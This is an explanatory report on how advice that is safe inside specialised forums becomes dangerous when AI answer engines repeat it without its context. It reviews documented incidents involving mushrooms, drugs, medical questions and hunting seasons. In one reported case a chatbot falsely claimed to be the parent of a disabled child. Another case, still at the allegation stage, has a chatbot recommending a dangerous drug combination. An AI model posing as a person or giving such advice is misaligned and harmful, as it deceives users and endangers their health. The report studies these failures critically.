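# How advice that is safe in a specialised community becomes dangerous when an AI system repeats it elsewhere

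## What it means for advice to be safe only in one place

People who share a risky or difficult pursuit often advise one another online. Foragers post photographs of mushrooms and ask what they have picked. Drug users trade *harm reduction* advice, which aims to make a risky activity less dangerous for people who will do it anyway. Patients with the same illness compare treatments. A *specialised forum* is an online group like these, centred on one activity, condition or trade, with its own rules and regular members. Much of the advice is sound for the people who read it there, partly because of what they already know and partly because somebody will usually object when a reply is wrong.

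That advice now reaches other people through *answer engines*, systems that reply to questions with text from a language model, usually drawing on web pages they have just looked up. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, have the largest reported audience, with over 2.5 billion monthly users according to chief executive Pichai's keynote, *I/O 2026* (2026). OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for its chatbot ChatGPT, though one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). Reddit, which hosts thousands of forums, has its own answer engine, Reddit Answers, which works from posts on the site.

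An AI system can give a forager's opinion to someone who has never picked a mushroom, in a neat paragraph with no sign of who first gave it, to whom, or after what checks. The advice can be dangerous even if the wording is exactly the forager's.

### What a forum's members take for granted

Forums can differ greatly even when they share a website. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit of Reddit Answers, describes Reddit's communities as having distinct norms and accumulated expertise. A question about a diagnosis would probably get different replies, in substance as well as tone, from a forum of clinicians, a patients' support group and a general chat forum. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that the same users quickly change their behaviour when they move between communities.

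A *local norm* is a rule or expectation, written or unwritten, that holds in one community but may not hold elsewhere. For instance, a foraging forum might forbid members from identifying a mushroom from a single photograph. Regulars can then assume that a confident identification is based on more than one photograph, but a stranger has no reason to assume this.

Advisers also leave out *assumed knowledge*, which is whatever they assume the reader already knows, has or has done. Someone answering a question about side effects in a patients' forum may assume that the reader has a confirmed diagnosis and a doctor monitoring them. People giving harm reduction advice assume that the reader has already decided to take the drug, and someone still undecided could easily read the same advice as encouragement. Advisers don't state these assumptions every time because regular members would find it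 tedious.

### Two routes from a post to an answer

Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, distinguish two pipelines that feed an answer engine: training and retrieval.

Before anyone asks the model a question, the developer trains it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts the text better. A forum post shifts the weights very slightly, as do billions of other passages. The finished model contains no record of which passage contributed to which later sentence, so it can repeat the gist of a thread without citing it.

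Forum posts make up a fair share of the raw text used to train language models. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of the web by format and found that 8.3% of it was comment sections and discussion forums, and another 0.8% was question-and-answer forums. A company's finished training set may look quite different, because developers change how much of each kind of text they include. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture that best suited MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, question-and-answer forums were among the formats whose share increased.

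Developers also pay for such text. Klonick and DiResta mention Reddit's licensing deals with OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth $60 to $70 million. This supply may shrink. In July, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) relayed reports that Reddit would let the Google deal lapse, and MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) said access to the site's old public data interface would end in March 2027. Neither change would remove what models have already learned from the posts.

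After a question arrives, a retrieval system searches for pages and selects passages from them. The model receives these passages along with the question, then writes its reply. Because the system has fetched the pages, it can link to them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes AI Overviews as summaries of retrieved pages, with links that are supposed to make every claim traceable.

AI search does carry forum posts to readers outside the forum. For *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), researchers typed the titles of 500 ordinary Reddit posts into Google by hand in April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 285 of them, and all 285 drew on Reddit content. Titles taken from Reddit favour Reddit pages, so the proportion of Overviews that draw on Reddit must be lower for everyday questions. Reddit's share of citations can also change quickly. Klonick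 and DiResta report an analytics firm's finding that its share in ChatGPT's search fell from 3.83% to about 0.5% within days in August 2026, and nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why.

An AI system's answer can draw on forum advice without linking to a forum. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 advice questions to two OpenAI models and let each model decide whether to search. GPT-5, released in August 2025 and since superseded, searched for 20% of them, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for 3.6%. The models answered the rest using only what they had learned in training, from forums and other sources. Even counting the runs in which the researchers forced a search, only 18 of 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit.

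A link beside a sentence is also weak evidence that the sentence came from the linked page. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,481 AI Overviews on health questions, of which 327 cited nothing. They estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements they could check had support on a cited page. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate by physicians' standards. One explanation they consider is that the model composes its answer first and the system finds matching pages afterwards. If so, a sentence with a link may still have come from the model's training.

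### The forager's reply

In a hypothetical case, a member of a foraging forum posts photographs of a mushroom and says where and when they found it. Other members examine the photographs and consider whether the species grows in that place and season. Then an experienced forager writes, "that one is fine, cook it well."

This reply is safe almost entirely because of its context. "That one" refers to a single mushroom in a particular set of photographs. "Fine" is the result of an identification that other people have just made publicly. The person replying gives only one instruction, to cook it well, and assumes that the member will cook the mushroom in the photographs and not something similar from the next tree.

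Now suppose someone in another country finds what looks like the same mushroom and asks an answer engine whether it is edible. The engine replies that experienced foragers consider it fine when well cooked. Advice about "that one" is now applied to a whole species, and the reader has to identify the mushroom but may not know this is necessary. This is *detachment*, the removal of advice from the community, thread and audience for which its author wrote it. If the reader has found a poisonous lookalike, cooking it well may not help, since cooking does not destroy the poisons of some of the deadliest species.

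### A test with three parts

A transfer of advice counts as this kind of failure when three things are true:

1. The advice was reasonable for its first readers.
2. The transfer removed something on which its safety depended.
3. The new reader could be harmed.

"Reasonable" is deliberately weaker than "correct". Advice is reasonable if a sensible member of the forum, with the knowledge and help available there, could follow it at a risk that such members accept. Harm reduction advice can be reasonable even though the activity remains dangerous.

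The second condition covers summaries that drop a *qualifier*, a word or clause that limits advice to certain people, amounts, places or conditions. It also covers advice repeated in full. The forager's sentence could arrive complete and the loss would be just as serious, because the checks were in other people's replies and the first reader already knew the rest. Theorists have described such losses using the terms context collapse and contextual integrity.

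Search engines have been sending strangers to forum threads for decades. Those strangers also lacked the knowledge that the community assumes, but they landed on the page with the photographs, questions and objections, so they missed less than someone who reads only an AI system's answer.

The third condition requires only that harm be possible, so a failure can exist before anyone is hurt. It also excludes trivial cases, such as a knitting tip that wastes some wool when taken out of context.

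### Neighbouring failures

Answer engines give bad advice for other reasons, and the remedies differ, so it is worth keeping the cases apart.

A model may invent advice rather than repeat it. Invented advice never had a community that kept it safe, so there is no lost context to restore. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. One overview that Agnoli and colleagues examined answered a parent's question about a child with a bumped head. It included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. The model may have invented this, but it could well have picked it up in training, because keeping a child awake after a knock to the head is old household advice.

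Some forum advice is wrong everywhere. If the experienced forager had misidentified the mushroom, the member who asked would have been the first person at risk. An answer engine that repeats the mistake endangers more people, but the advice was already dangerous on the forum.

Planted marketing fails the first condition in a different way. Klonick and DiResta note that brands work to get retrieval systems to pick up their content. When a seller poses as a satisfied member in the hope that an answer engine will repeat the praise, the post isn't honest advice even to the forum. The seller writes it to reach outsiders, and the useful remedy is to catch the seller.

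Jokes are a borderline case. Someone posts an absurd suggestion that the regulars recognise as a joke, and an answer engine repeats it as serious advice. The second and third conditions hold, because the transfer removes the shared understanding that kept the post harmless, and a reader who follows it could get hurt. The first is doubtful, because the post was reasonable as a joke and nobody offered it as advice. Jokes also differ from the forager's reply, which becomes advice that a suitable reader can follow once the photographs, place and season are restored, whereas restoring a joke's context leaves no advice for anyone to follow. It seems best to treat jokes taken literally as closely related to this failure but count them separately.

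### The same words, two audiences

A small calculation shows how identical wording can carry very different risks. All the numbers in it are invented. Take the forager's reply and suppose that harm comes only to readers who lack the assumed knowledge, act on the advice, and see no correction first:

Harm per 1,000 readers = 1,000 × share lacking the assumed knowledge × chance of acting × chance that no correction is seen first × chance of harm

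| Invented value | Forum | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share lacking the assumed knowledge | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Chance of acting | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that no correction is seen first | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Chance of harm | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Harm per 1,000 readers** | **0.3** | **13.3** |

Of the forum's 1,000 readers, 50 lack the knowledge needed to follow the advice safely, 10 of those act on it, and 3 of the 10 do so without having seen a correction. One in ten of those comes to harm, so the expected number of people harmed is 0.3. Of 1,000 readers of the answer engine, 700 lack the knowledge, 140 of those act, and 133 of the 140 have seen no correction, so the expected number harmed is 13.3. The risk per reader is about 44 times higher even though the advice is the same, so nobody could detect the increase by studying the advice alone.

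The change of audience accounts for a factor of 14 and the loss of correction for a factor of a little over 3. If the answer engine's readers were as likely to see a correction as the forum's readers, and nothing else changed, the figure would fall from 13.3 to 4.2. If they were instead as knowledgeable as the forum's readers, but no more likely to see a correction than before, it would fall to 0.95. These numbers are invented, and others would give different factors. The high value for missed corrections is at least plausible, since Agnoli and colleagues, citing a 2025 analysis by the Pew Research Center, report that people who get an AI Overview rarely check it against its sources.

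These rates apply to audiences of different sizes. If 2,000 people read the thread and 100,000 receive the answer, the expected number harmed is 0.6 in the forum and 1,330 outside it.

The formula is crude. It treats the factors as independent, but a novice may be both less likely to notice a correction and more nervous about eating a wild mushroom. The most doubtful assumption is that both groups are equally likely to act on the advice. A fluent answer might embolden people, or most of the answer engine's readers might just be curious and have no mushroom in hand. But with the other values fixed, the two risks are equal only if about one in 220 of the answer engine's readers acts on the advice, compared with one in five in the forum.

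## Documented failures and how far they can be traced to a community

Journalists, doctors and lawyers have described several incidents in which an AI system gave advice that may have been taken out of its proper setting. Few of them fit the three-part test neatly. When someone has found the forum post behind an answer, the post was a joke or advice that looks poor in any setting, and no account of these incidents mentions an injury. People were harmed in other incidents, but nobody has shown that the advice came from a forum.

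### Glue on pizza

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Soon afterwards somebody searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", and a screenshot of the result spread on social media. Among other remedies, the overview suggested adding non-toxic glue to the sauce.

Internet users quickly found the apparent source of the glue advice. According to Landymore's *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, it was almost certainly an 11-year-old Reddit comment in a thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". The comment had only eight upvotes, and the top comment in the thread sensibly blamed too much sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes more of the joke, which said that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and that any kind would work as long as it was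 non-toxic.

The overview kept that last condition, so a check for missing qualifiers would have passed the answer. In the thread, the condition was a mock precaution in an absurd joke recipe, but in the overview it looked like a real one.

The overview can be traced to the comment fairly confidently. Their wording is very close, the thread's title nearly matches the search, and Google gave glue on pizza as an example of trouble with "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". It is less clear whether the comment reached the overview through training or retrieval. Landymore blamed training, and 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million* presented the answer as what Google was getting for its licensing fee. But Google said that AI Overviews show only information that top web results support, which points to retrieval. Retrieval also fits better because a search about cheese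 and pizza could easily turn up an obscure thread with almost the same title.

Google first responded that many of the odd answers came from uncommon searches and that some of the screenshots were fakes. In a fuller explanation, it said overviews usually go wrong when the system misreads a query, misreads a nuance of language or has little good material to draw on. Its example of the last problem was a search for how many rocks a person should eat. Hardly anyone has written seriously about that, and the overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, says the article apparently came from the satirical newspaper the *Onion*. Republishing it removed some of its context before any AI system retrieved it, because people expect jokes from the *Onion* but not from a geology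 company. Google said it had since limited its use of satire, and of user-generated content in answers where that content could mislead.

The evidence for tracing the advice to its source also changed within weeks. In June 2024, Roytburg relayed The Verge's finding that Google still recommended glue when asked how much of it to put on a pizza, but now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Fortune reporters tried similar searches and got no overview. Someone who began looking for the source in June might never have found the Reddit comment.

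None of these accounts mentions anyone falling ill, and as a joke taken literally the case counts separately from detached advice.

### Reddit Answers under a medical thread

In October 2025 a healthcare worker posted in the Reddit forum r/FamilyMedicine and noticed a link below the post to text from Reddit Answers. Reddit was showing such links in its mobile app as "Related Answers". 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* describes one titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", which suggested kratom, a plant extract with opioid-like effects. The US Food and Drug Administration warns consumers against kratom because of the risk of liver damage, seizures and addiction.

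Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes the worker's account. The first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take large amounts of kratom. The worker then asked Reddit Answers about medical uses of heroin. One reply warned about addiction and linked to crisis services. Another led to a post whose writer claimed that heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain, and the worker read that post as encouraging others to switch to heroin too. KnowTechie quotes the key sentence as "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances."

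Like "that one" in the forager's reply, "those instances" refers to something the writer must have described earlier. "Ironically" suggests that the writer knew how strange the claim would sound. Someone who reads only this sentence can't tell which instances the writer meant or what the writer had already tried.

Even where they first appeared, the posts were probably not reasonable. People in pain can honestly describe what helped them, and others with the same condition may value the account. But it is hard to imagine a forum whose members know enough to safely tell strangers to stop taking prescribed medicines.

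A single post may not represent its forum either. PPC Land describes campaigns in which peptide sellers pay real people to post on Reddit in order to influence the answers of ChatGPT and Google. There is no sign that anyone paid for the kratom or heroin posts. Even so, tracing an answer to a community requires finding both the post behind it and how other members received that post.

The worker also objected to where the answers appeared, because readers could easily think r/FamilyMedicine endorsed them. Posts written for other communities seemed to have a medical authority that their writers never claimed.

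Moderators, the volunteers who run Reddit's forums, complained that they could not switch off Reddit Answers. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that moderators of other health forums joined the complaint and said they could not even flag a dangerous answer. One answer about fever in newborns mixed accurate steps with potentially dangerous ones.

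Reddit replied that "Related Answers" on sensitive topics would no longer appear on conversation pages. It added that Reddit Answers excludes material from private, quarantined and adult communities, and some mature topics. Engadget asked which topics the change covered but had received no reply when it published. A Reddit administrator told moderators that the company would keep adjusting the feature, but r/FamilyMedicine kept a notice at the top of its page telling every user to disregard it.

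The change dealt with the false endorsement, at least on topics Reddit counted as sensitive, but it did not give moderators the switch they wanted. Reddit Answers might still cite the same posts to someone who opened the feature and asked about pain directly. The accounts describe a health worker testing the system, but no patient who followed its advice.

### Chatbots placed inside groups

In November 2024, Meta added a chatbot called FungiFriend to a Facebook mushroom identification group with 13,500 members, where beginners often ask what they have found. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips* reports that a member asked the bot how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*. This mushroom accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one death, though people once thought it was edible. FungiFriend replied that the mushroom was "edible but rare" and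 listed several cooking methods that "some enthusiasts" had mentioned.

Nobody has found these enthusiasts, and the bot may have invented them. It may equally have drawn on an old field guide or forum post from the time when foragers still ate the species. In that case the advice would have been reasonable when it was written, and the most important detail the bot left out would be the date.

The loss of correction is much clearer. Rick Claypool, a forager and research director at the consumer group Public Citizen, told 404 Media that when someone posts poor information publicly in the group, several others may well correct it. Conversations with FungiFriend were private, so the group's experienced foragers would not see its answers and could not correct them. Facebook also listed the bot as the first option when members opened the group on a phone, which is how many of them post from the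 woods. Claypool expected its users to be mostly nervous beginners who feared asking a stupid question.

A moderator said that Meta had added the bot automatically and that the group was removing it. Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media. 404 Media did not report any poisoning, and the person who asked about the mushroom may well have been testing the bot, since they used its Latin name.

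An earlier, less dangerous case shows another thing that members take for granted, which is that people who describe an experience have had it. In April 2024 a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City families asked about others' experience of the city's gifted programmes with a "2e" child, one who is both academically advanced and disabled. The top-ranked comment came from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. It claimed to have such a child, praised a specific public school that the child supposedly attended, and added that it had heard mixed reviews of another programme. 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* confirmed that the post was real. The chatbot later apologised and said it had no "personal experiences or children".

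In a parents' group, a member who says "I have a child" normally has one. The question asked for a parent's experience, and the comment was worded like a parent's account but described no one's actual experience. A model could have learned this wording from thousands of real parents' posts, but no one has matched the comment to any of them. The comment fails the first condition because no parent gave this advice to anyone. Unlike FungiFriend's replies, it appeared in public, where tens of thousands of parents could see it and object.

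### A search feature built from patients' discussions

In March 2025 Google announced "What People Suggest", a search feature that used AI to sort online health discussions into themes and show them to people searching for health information. Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* gives the example of someone with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise. The feature was available on mobile devices in the United States and linked to the discussions. Schoon's *Google scraps ‘What people suggest’ feature that pulled health tips from Reddit* reports that it drew largely on Reddit, X, Quora and other forums.

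A year later, Google had removed the feature. KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers* summarises the Guardian's report of 16 March 2026, which relied on three people familiar with the decision. Google confirmed the removal and said it had happened months earlier, as part of a "broader simplification" of the results page. A spokesperson said the decision had nothing to do with quality or safety. Schoon points out that when Google announced in November 2025 that it was phasing out some little-used features, it did not name this one.

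The timing suggests that Google may instead have dropped "What People Suggest" because of criticism of its AI health answers. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation in which health experts called some AI Overviews misleading. Google disputed parts of it but later removed overviews for certain health searches. Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes ‘What People Suggest,’ Expands Health AI Tools* (2026) reports the two events together. However, if Google had already dropped the feature months before March, the January criticism may have come too late to be the cause. None of these reports gives an example of a harmful answer from "What People Suggest", so the feature is an example of the transfer of advice, not of a failure. Unlike the pizza overview, the feature had a label telling readers that the suggestions came from other people.

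### Harm without a known forum

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in August, describes the most serious medical case with a published clinical account. A 60-year-old man who had read about the harm done by table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. He had bromide poisoning, and recovered after three weeks in hospital.

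The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT and acknowledge that they cannot know what it told him. He reported reading that bromide can replace chloride, which they thought probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its reply also included bromide. It noted that context matters but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

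The report warns of "decontextualized information", but the missing context is the purpose of the question, so this differs from detachment, though the two sound similar. The report compares the AI system with a medical expert, who would be unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. A statement that bromide can replace chloride might be proper in a conversation about chemistry, and nothing shows that this one came from a forum or any particular community. The man may also have removed some of the context himself, if he asked about chloride without mentioning food. The doctors' own test question, as they describe it, did not mention food.

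Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI referred the publication to its terms, which say that its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment and that users should not substitute their output for professional advice. A spokesperson added that the company trains its products to encourage people to seek professional advice.

The second case is a lawsuit, so its account of what ChatGPT said is an allegation. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025. A toxicology report found that a mixture of alcohol, kratom and the prescription sedative Xanax had probably stopped his breathing. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use with him, but that an updated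 model began coaching him in 2024. On the day of the overdose, ChatGPT allegedly recommended combining Xanax with kratom. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) adds that the suggestion was meant to treat nausea from the kratom.

The complaint also says that ChatGPT gave some warnings. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT told Nelson that mixing sedatives like Xanax with certain other drugs could be dangerous, but never advised him to seek urgent medical attention. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It said that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that the company had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive situations.

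The allegations in these reports do not identify a harm reduction forum as the source of such replies, though the replies may sound like posts from one. By the family's account, Nelson had used ChatGPT since 2023 and it tailored its suggestions to the effects he said he wanted, so it had a good deal of information about him, unlike an AI Overview that reaches a complete stranger. His trust in ChatGPT is more relevant, because few people would trust one stranger's forum post as much. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he once told his mother ChatGPT had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right".

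In the third case the error is easy to check, because the correct answer is in a public rulebook. In September 2026 a woman in Kodiak, Alaska, searched for "Alaska snipe season". The AI Overview gave 1 September as the opening date for hunting snipe, a small wading bird. That date is correct in some parts of Alaska but not in Kodiak (Wilkins, 2026, *Woman Calls Police on Herself*). She shot three birds, learned that the general waterfowl season did not open until 8 October, and reported herself. The wildlife officer tried a similar search and got similar results, though he wrote that more research would have given her the right date. A spokesman for the state's Department of Public Safety expected more such cases (Brooks, 2026, *Misleading Google AI instructions cause Kodiak woman to be cited*).

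The overview gave a date that was right only for certain places, but left out that restriction. This is a clear example of a lost qualifier, and it led to a legal penalty. But the rule originally came from the state, and nobody has shown that a hunters' forum played any part.

Official documents can lose context in other ways. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1251* describes an earlier case in which a hunter in Idaho reportedly received a citation for hunting a day early after relying on an AI-generated search result that had drawn on a failed proposal. Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *AI-generated information can be inaccurate* describes AI results that treated failed bills as current law, although the legislature's website showed that the bills had failed. Runberg's (2026) *Minnesota DNR cautions hunters, anglers to avoid AI for researching season info* reports that some Minnesota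 hunters have admitted using AI to check zones and season dates. This loss of context can happen with any text whose place, date or status matters, whether or not it comes from a forum, if the answer leaves that detail out.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Source found? | Reasonable in place? | What went missing? | Harm shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza, 2024 | Yes, almost certainly one Reddit comment | Only as a joke | The knowledge that it was a joke | No |
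| Reddit Answers on kratom and heroin, 2025 | Yes, Reddit posts | Doubtful | The writers' circumstances and their own forum | No |
| FungiFriend, 2024 | No, only "some enthusiasts" | Unknown, perhaps once | Public correction, possibly the date | No |
| Meta AI as a parent, 2024 | No | No real parent gave it | A real person's experience | No |
| "What People Suggest", 2025 | Forums in general | Varies, no answer documented | Unknown | No |
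| Bromide poisoning, 2025 | No | Perhaps in chemistry or cleaning | The purpose of the substitution | Yes, though the chat is lost |
| Sam Nelson's death, 2025 | No | Unknown | Unknown | A death, with ChatGPT's part alleged |
| Alaska snipe season, 2026 | No forum, though official rules give the date | Yes, in some regions | The regions | Yes, a citation |

The Alaska case comes closest to passing the test, but its source was a state's hunting rules, not a forum's advice. The Reddit Answers case has the clearest link to real posts that somebody might act on, but it fails the test if those posts were already unreasonable in their original setting. None of the cases in the table shows sound forum advice hurting someone after an AI system repeated it elsewhere.

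### Why the cases give no rate

The missing example could mean that such harm is rare or that it is hard to detect. Someone who falls ill after following a chatbot's advice may not mention the chatbot, and the man with bromide poisoning did so only after his mind had begun to clear. Even if the patient mentions it, the conversation may be gone, and asking the same question again can produce a different answer. If the answer includes a link, the advice may not have come from the linked page, as Agnoli and colleagues' work on health overviews suggests.

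The incidents also became public for reasons that have little to do with how often they happen. The glue answer was funny, the Alaskan hunter reported herself, and a health worker recognised the kratom advice as dangerous, which the most vulnerable readers could not have done. Public reports can also exaggerate the problem, because screenshots are easy to fake. Google said that widely shared overviews about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had never appeared.

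In 2024 Google published one rate, reporting content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That is reassuring about obviously harmful or obscene answers but much less informative about detached advice, since an answer with a hunting date from the wrong region might violate no content policy. Counting unique queries also leaves out how many people made each search, so one bad answer to a popular question would count once.

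The marketing firm BrightEdge estimated at the time that the share of searches showing an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed this, telling Roytburg that the firm's queries were not a representative sample.

Reports from hospitals also cannot establish how often chatbot advice causes harm. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that poison control centres and emergency departments have seen patients who acted on chatbot advice about drug interactions. It also cites a 2024 study in which chatbots often answered questions about substance use well but occasionally gave dangerous misinformation. Emergency department records leave out people who received good advice and stayed at home. To calculate how often chatbots cause harm, researchers would need to know how many people asked, what each was told, and how many would have come to the same harm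 by reading the original thread.

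## How a community keeps risky advice safe

The forager who wrote "that one is fine, cook it well" relied on what members already knew and on somebody objecting if the answer was wrong. Some communities also set entry requirements or make people answer questions before giving them advice. Researchers have measured members' objections more than any other safeguard. Most of the other evidence comes from descriptions of particular communities, which can show that a safeguard exists but seldom how much harm it prevents.

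### Common ground

In their 1991 chapter "Grounding in Communication", the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used the term *common ground* for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know that they share. Knowing what is shared matters because an adviser can safely leave out a warning only if the reader already knows about the danger and the adviser has good reason to think so.

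People check that they understand each other as they talk. One person says something, the other gives some sign of having understood, and they move on once the understanding is good enough for their purpose. Advice about a mushroom that someone is about to eat needs much more checking than a film recommendation. Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their joint effort low, which explains why advisers don't state what they assume the other person knows. On a forum, the adviser can check only the person who asked. If that person answers a question about the mushroom's gills sensibly, they probably know what gills are, but the adviser can't tell whether readers who post nothing know too.

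Rick Claypool, the forager who criticised FungiFriend, says in *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation* (2024) that he owes much of his knowledge to experienced members of clubs in western Pennsylvania, Boston and Rhode Island. But in November 2019, a few months after he began cooking wild mushrooms, he picked a basket of honey mushrooms that he had identified from books, websites and an app. He knew little about them except that they were edible and that people compared them with shiitake. After eating some he felt unwell, and started reading about a deadly lookalike that can grow in the same place at the same time. He became dizzy, fell down and called an ambulance.

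He had not eaten the lookalike. He seems to have had a panic attack, possibly set off by the mild indigestion that undercooked honey mushrooms often cause. "Edible" was correct, but an experienced forager would also have named the lookalike and mentioned the need for thorough cooking. Claypool writes that experienced foragers generally say how confident they are in an identification and suggest further checks to rule out toxic species.

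Foraging knowledge is also tied to a place. Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues (2026), in *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings*, describe 39 poisonings in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026, which led to three liver transplants and four deaths. Many of the patients had previously foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. Their knowledge was presumably sound there, but it became dangerous when they applied it in California, even without an AI system repeating it. Even local experience may not have been enough that season. According to the state health department's page *Poisonous Mushrooms* (CDPH), the deadly species were growing in areas where they are not typically found.

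### An exam before the advice

Some communities take steps to ensure that people have the knowledge their advice assumes. People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin, and too much of it can kill them. Some patients and their families have developed open-source software that reads a glucose sensor and automatically adjusts an insulin pump. *Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* explains that each user has to build their own system and uses it at their own risk.

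One such system is AndroidAPS, an app for Android phones. New users must complete eleven objectives in sequence to unlock all its features, according to AndroidAPS's *Completing the Objectives*. The third is a multiple-choice exam. A wrong answer locks the question for an hour, and the options may appear in a different order next time so that the user has to read them again. Anyone who is stuck can search the project's Facebook and Discord groups, where members give hints or point to the relevant part of the documentation.

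For at least the next seven days, the app only suggests changes, and the user enters them on the pump by hand. When the app first acts by itself, it can cut insulin as glucose falls but can increase insulin very little. This stage lasts at least five days. Nobody can skip these waits. They add up to 20 days in the first eight objectives, and completing those eight takes about six weeks, according to an estimate in the documentation. The remaining three objectives unlock more advanced features and take at least 28 days each.

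When a member asks the group about an advanced feature, the others can therefore assume that the person has passed the exam, watched the app's suggestions for a week and used a restricted version of it. These requirements also give some protection when advice leaves the group, because an outsider who reads about a feature still can't switch it on. But they don't protect someone who takes a general remark about insulin from the same discussion and applies it to a different pump.

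The difficulty of building the app used to be a second barrier, more or less by accident. AndroidAPS's *Browser build* says that medical device regulations prevent the project from offering a finished app, so users must build their own copy and must not pass it on. They once needed programming software on a computer to do this, but AndroidAPS's *Building AAPS* now recommends a method that works in a phone's browser. The building step never tested whether users understood insulin, but it probably discouraged casual ones, and old posts may have been written for more technical readers than the group has today.

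Studies of people who use these systems have had encouraging results. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a Polish study by Gawrecki and colleagues (2021) in which 12 people used AndroidAPS for 12 weeks. The share of time their glucose stayed in the target range rose from 68% to 79.3%, and none had a severe low. In a British study from the same year, 30 people with home-built systems spent 78.5% of the time in range, compared with 68.2% for 38 people with a commercial one. These are small groups of motivated people, and neither study compared users who had worked through the objectives with those who had not, so the results could be due to the software rather than the objectives.

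*Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* calls this community highly organised compared with others whose members treat themselves, but says professional groups have advised clinicians against recommending the systems. The US Food and Drug Administration also warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient had an accidental insulin overdose.

The exam also tests people's knowledge only after they have made the important decision of which system to use. In *Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Children and Adolescents and Their Caregivers*, the parent or carer of a ten-year-old girl in Finland describes joining an online group, asking around, and choosing a system because people said it was the most advanced of three.

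### Questions before an answer

Mushroom identifiers often build safeguards into the way questions are asked. The Facebook group "Poisons Help; Emergency Identification for Mushrooms & Plants" is for cases where a person or pet has eaten an unknown mushroom, or eaten or touched an unknown plant. Science Friday's *How A Facebook Group Helps People Identify Mysterious Mushrooms* (2022) interviewed its co-founder Kerry Woodfield, a British foraging instructor. Before the group existed, frightened parents and pet owners posted in many groups at once, and other members tagged the few people they knew to be good at identification. In one case, a five-year-old who couldn't speak had eaten a mushroom from a genus of more than 600 species. The mushroom was harmless, but Woodfield and the other identifiers worried about what would happen when they were all asleep or at work. They recruited over 200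 botanists and mycologists from around the world, and by 2022 the group had over 130,000 members.

*A Good Emergency Resource* (Griswold, 2022) reports that the group's rules require anyone asking for help to give the location, the patient's species and the time since contact, and to post clear photographs with something that shows scale. Place names must not be abbreviated, because volunteers need to know who has the right local knowledge. Even a full name can be ambiguous, as "Georgia" once was. Poison Control, an American poison advice service, refers people to the group in *Plant Identification Help* and asks for further details, including symptoms and when they began. It also asks for photographs of the whole mushroom, its gills, stem and cap, and the place where it grew.

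By the time a volunteer replies, the asker has supplied most of the details "that one" stood for in the forager's answer. Experts on dangerous animals ask for similar details. *The role of social media in public health awareness* describes a Facebook group about snakes and scorpions in Sudan where people who post a photograph give the country, state, and city or village.

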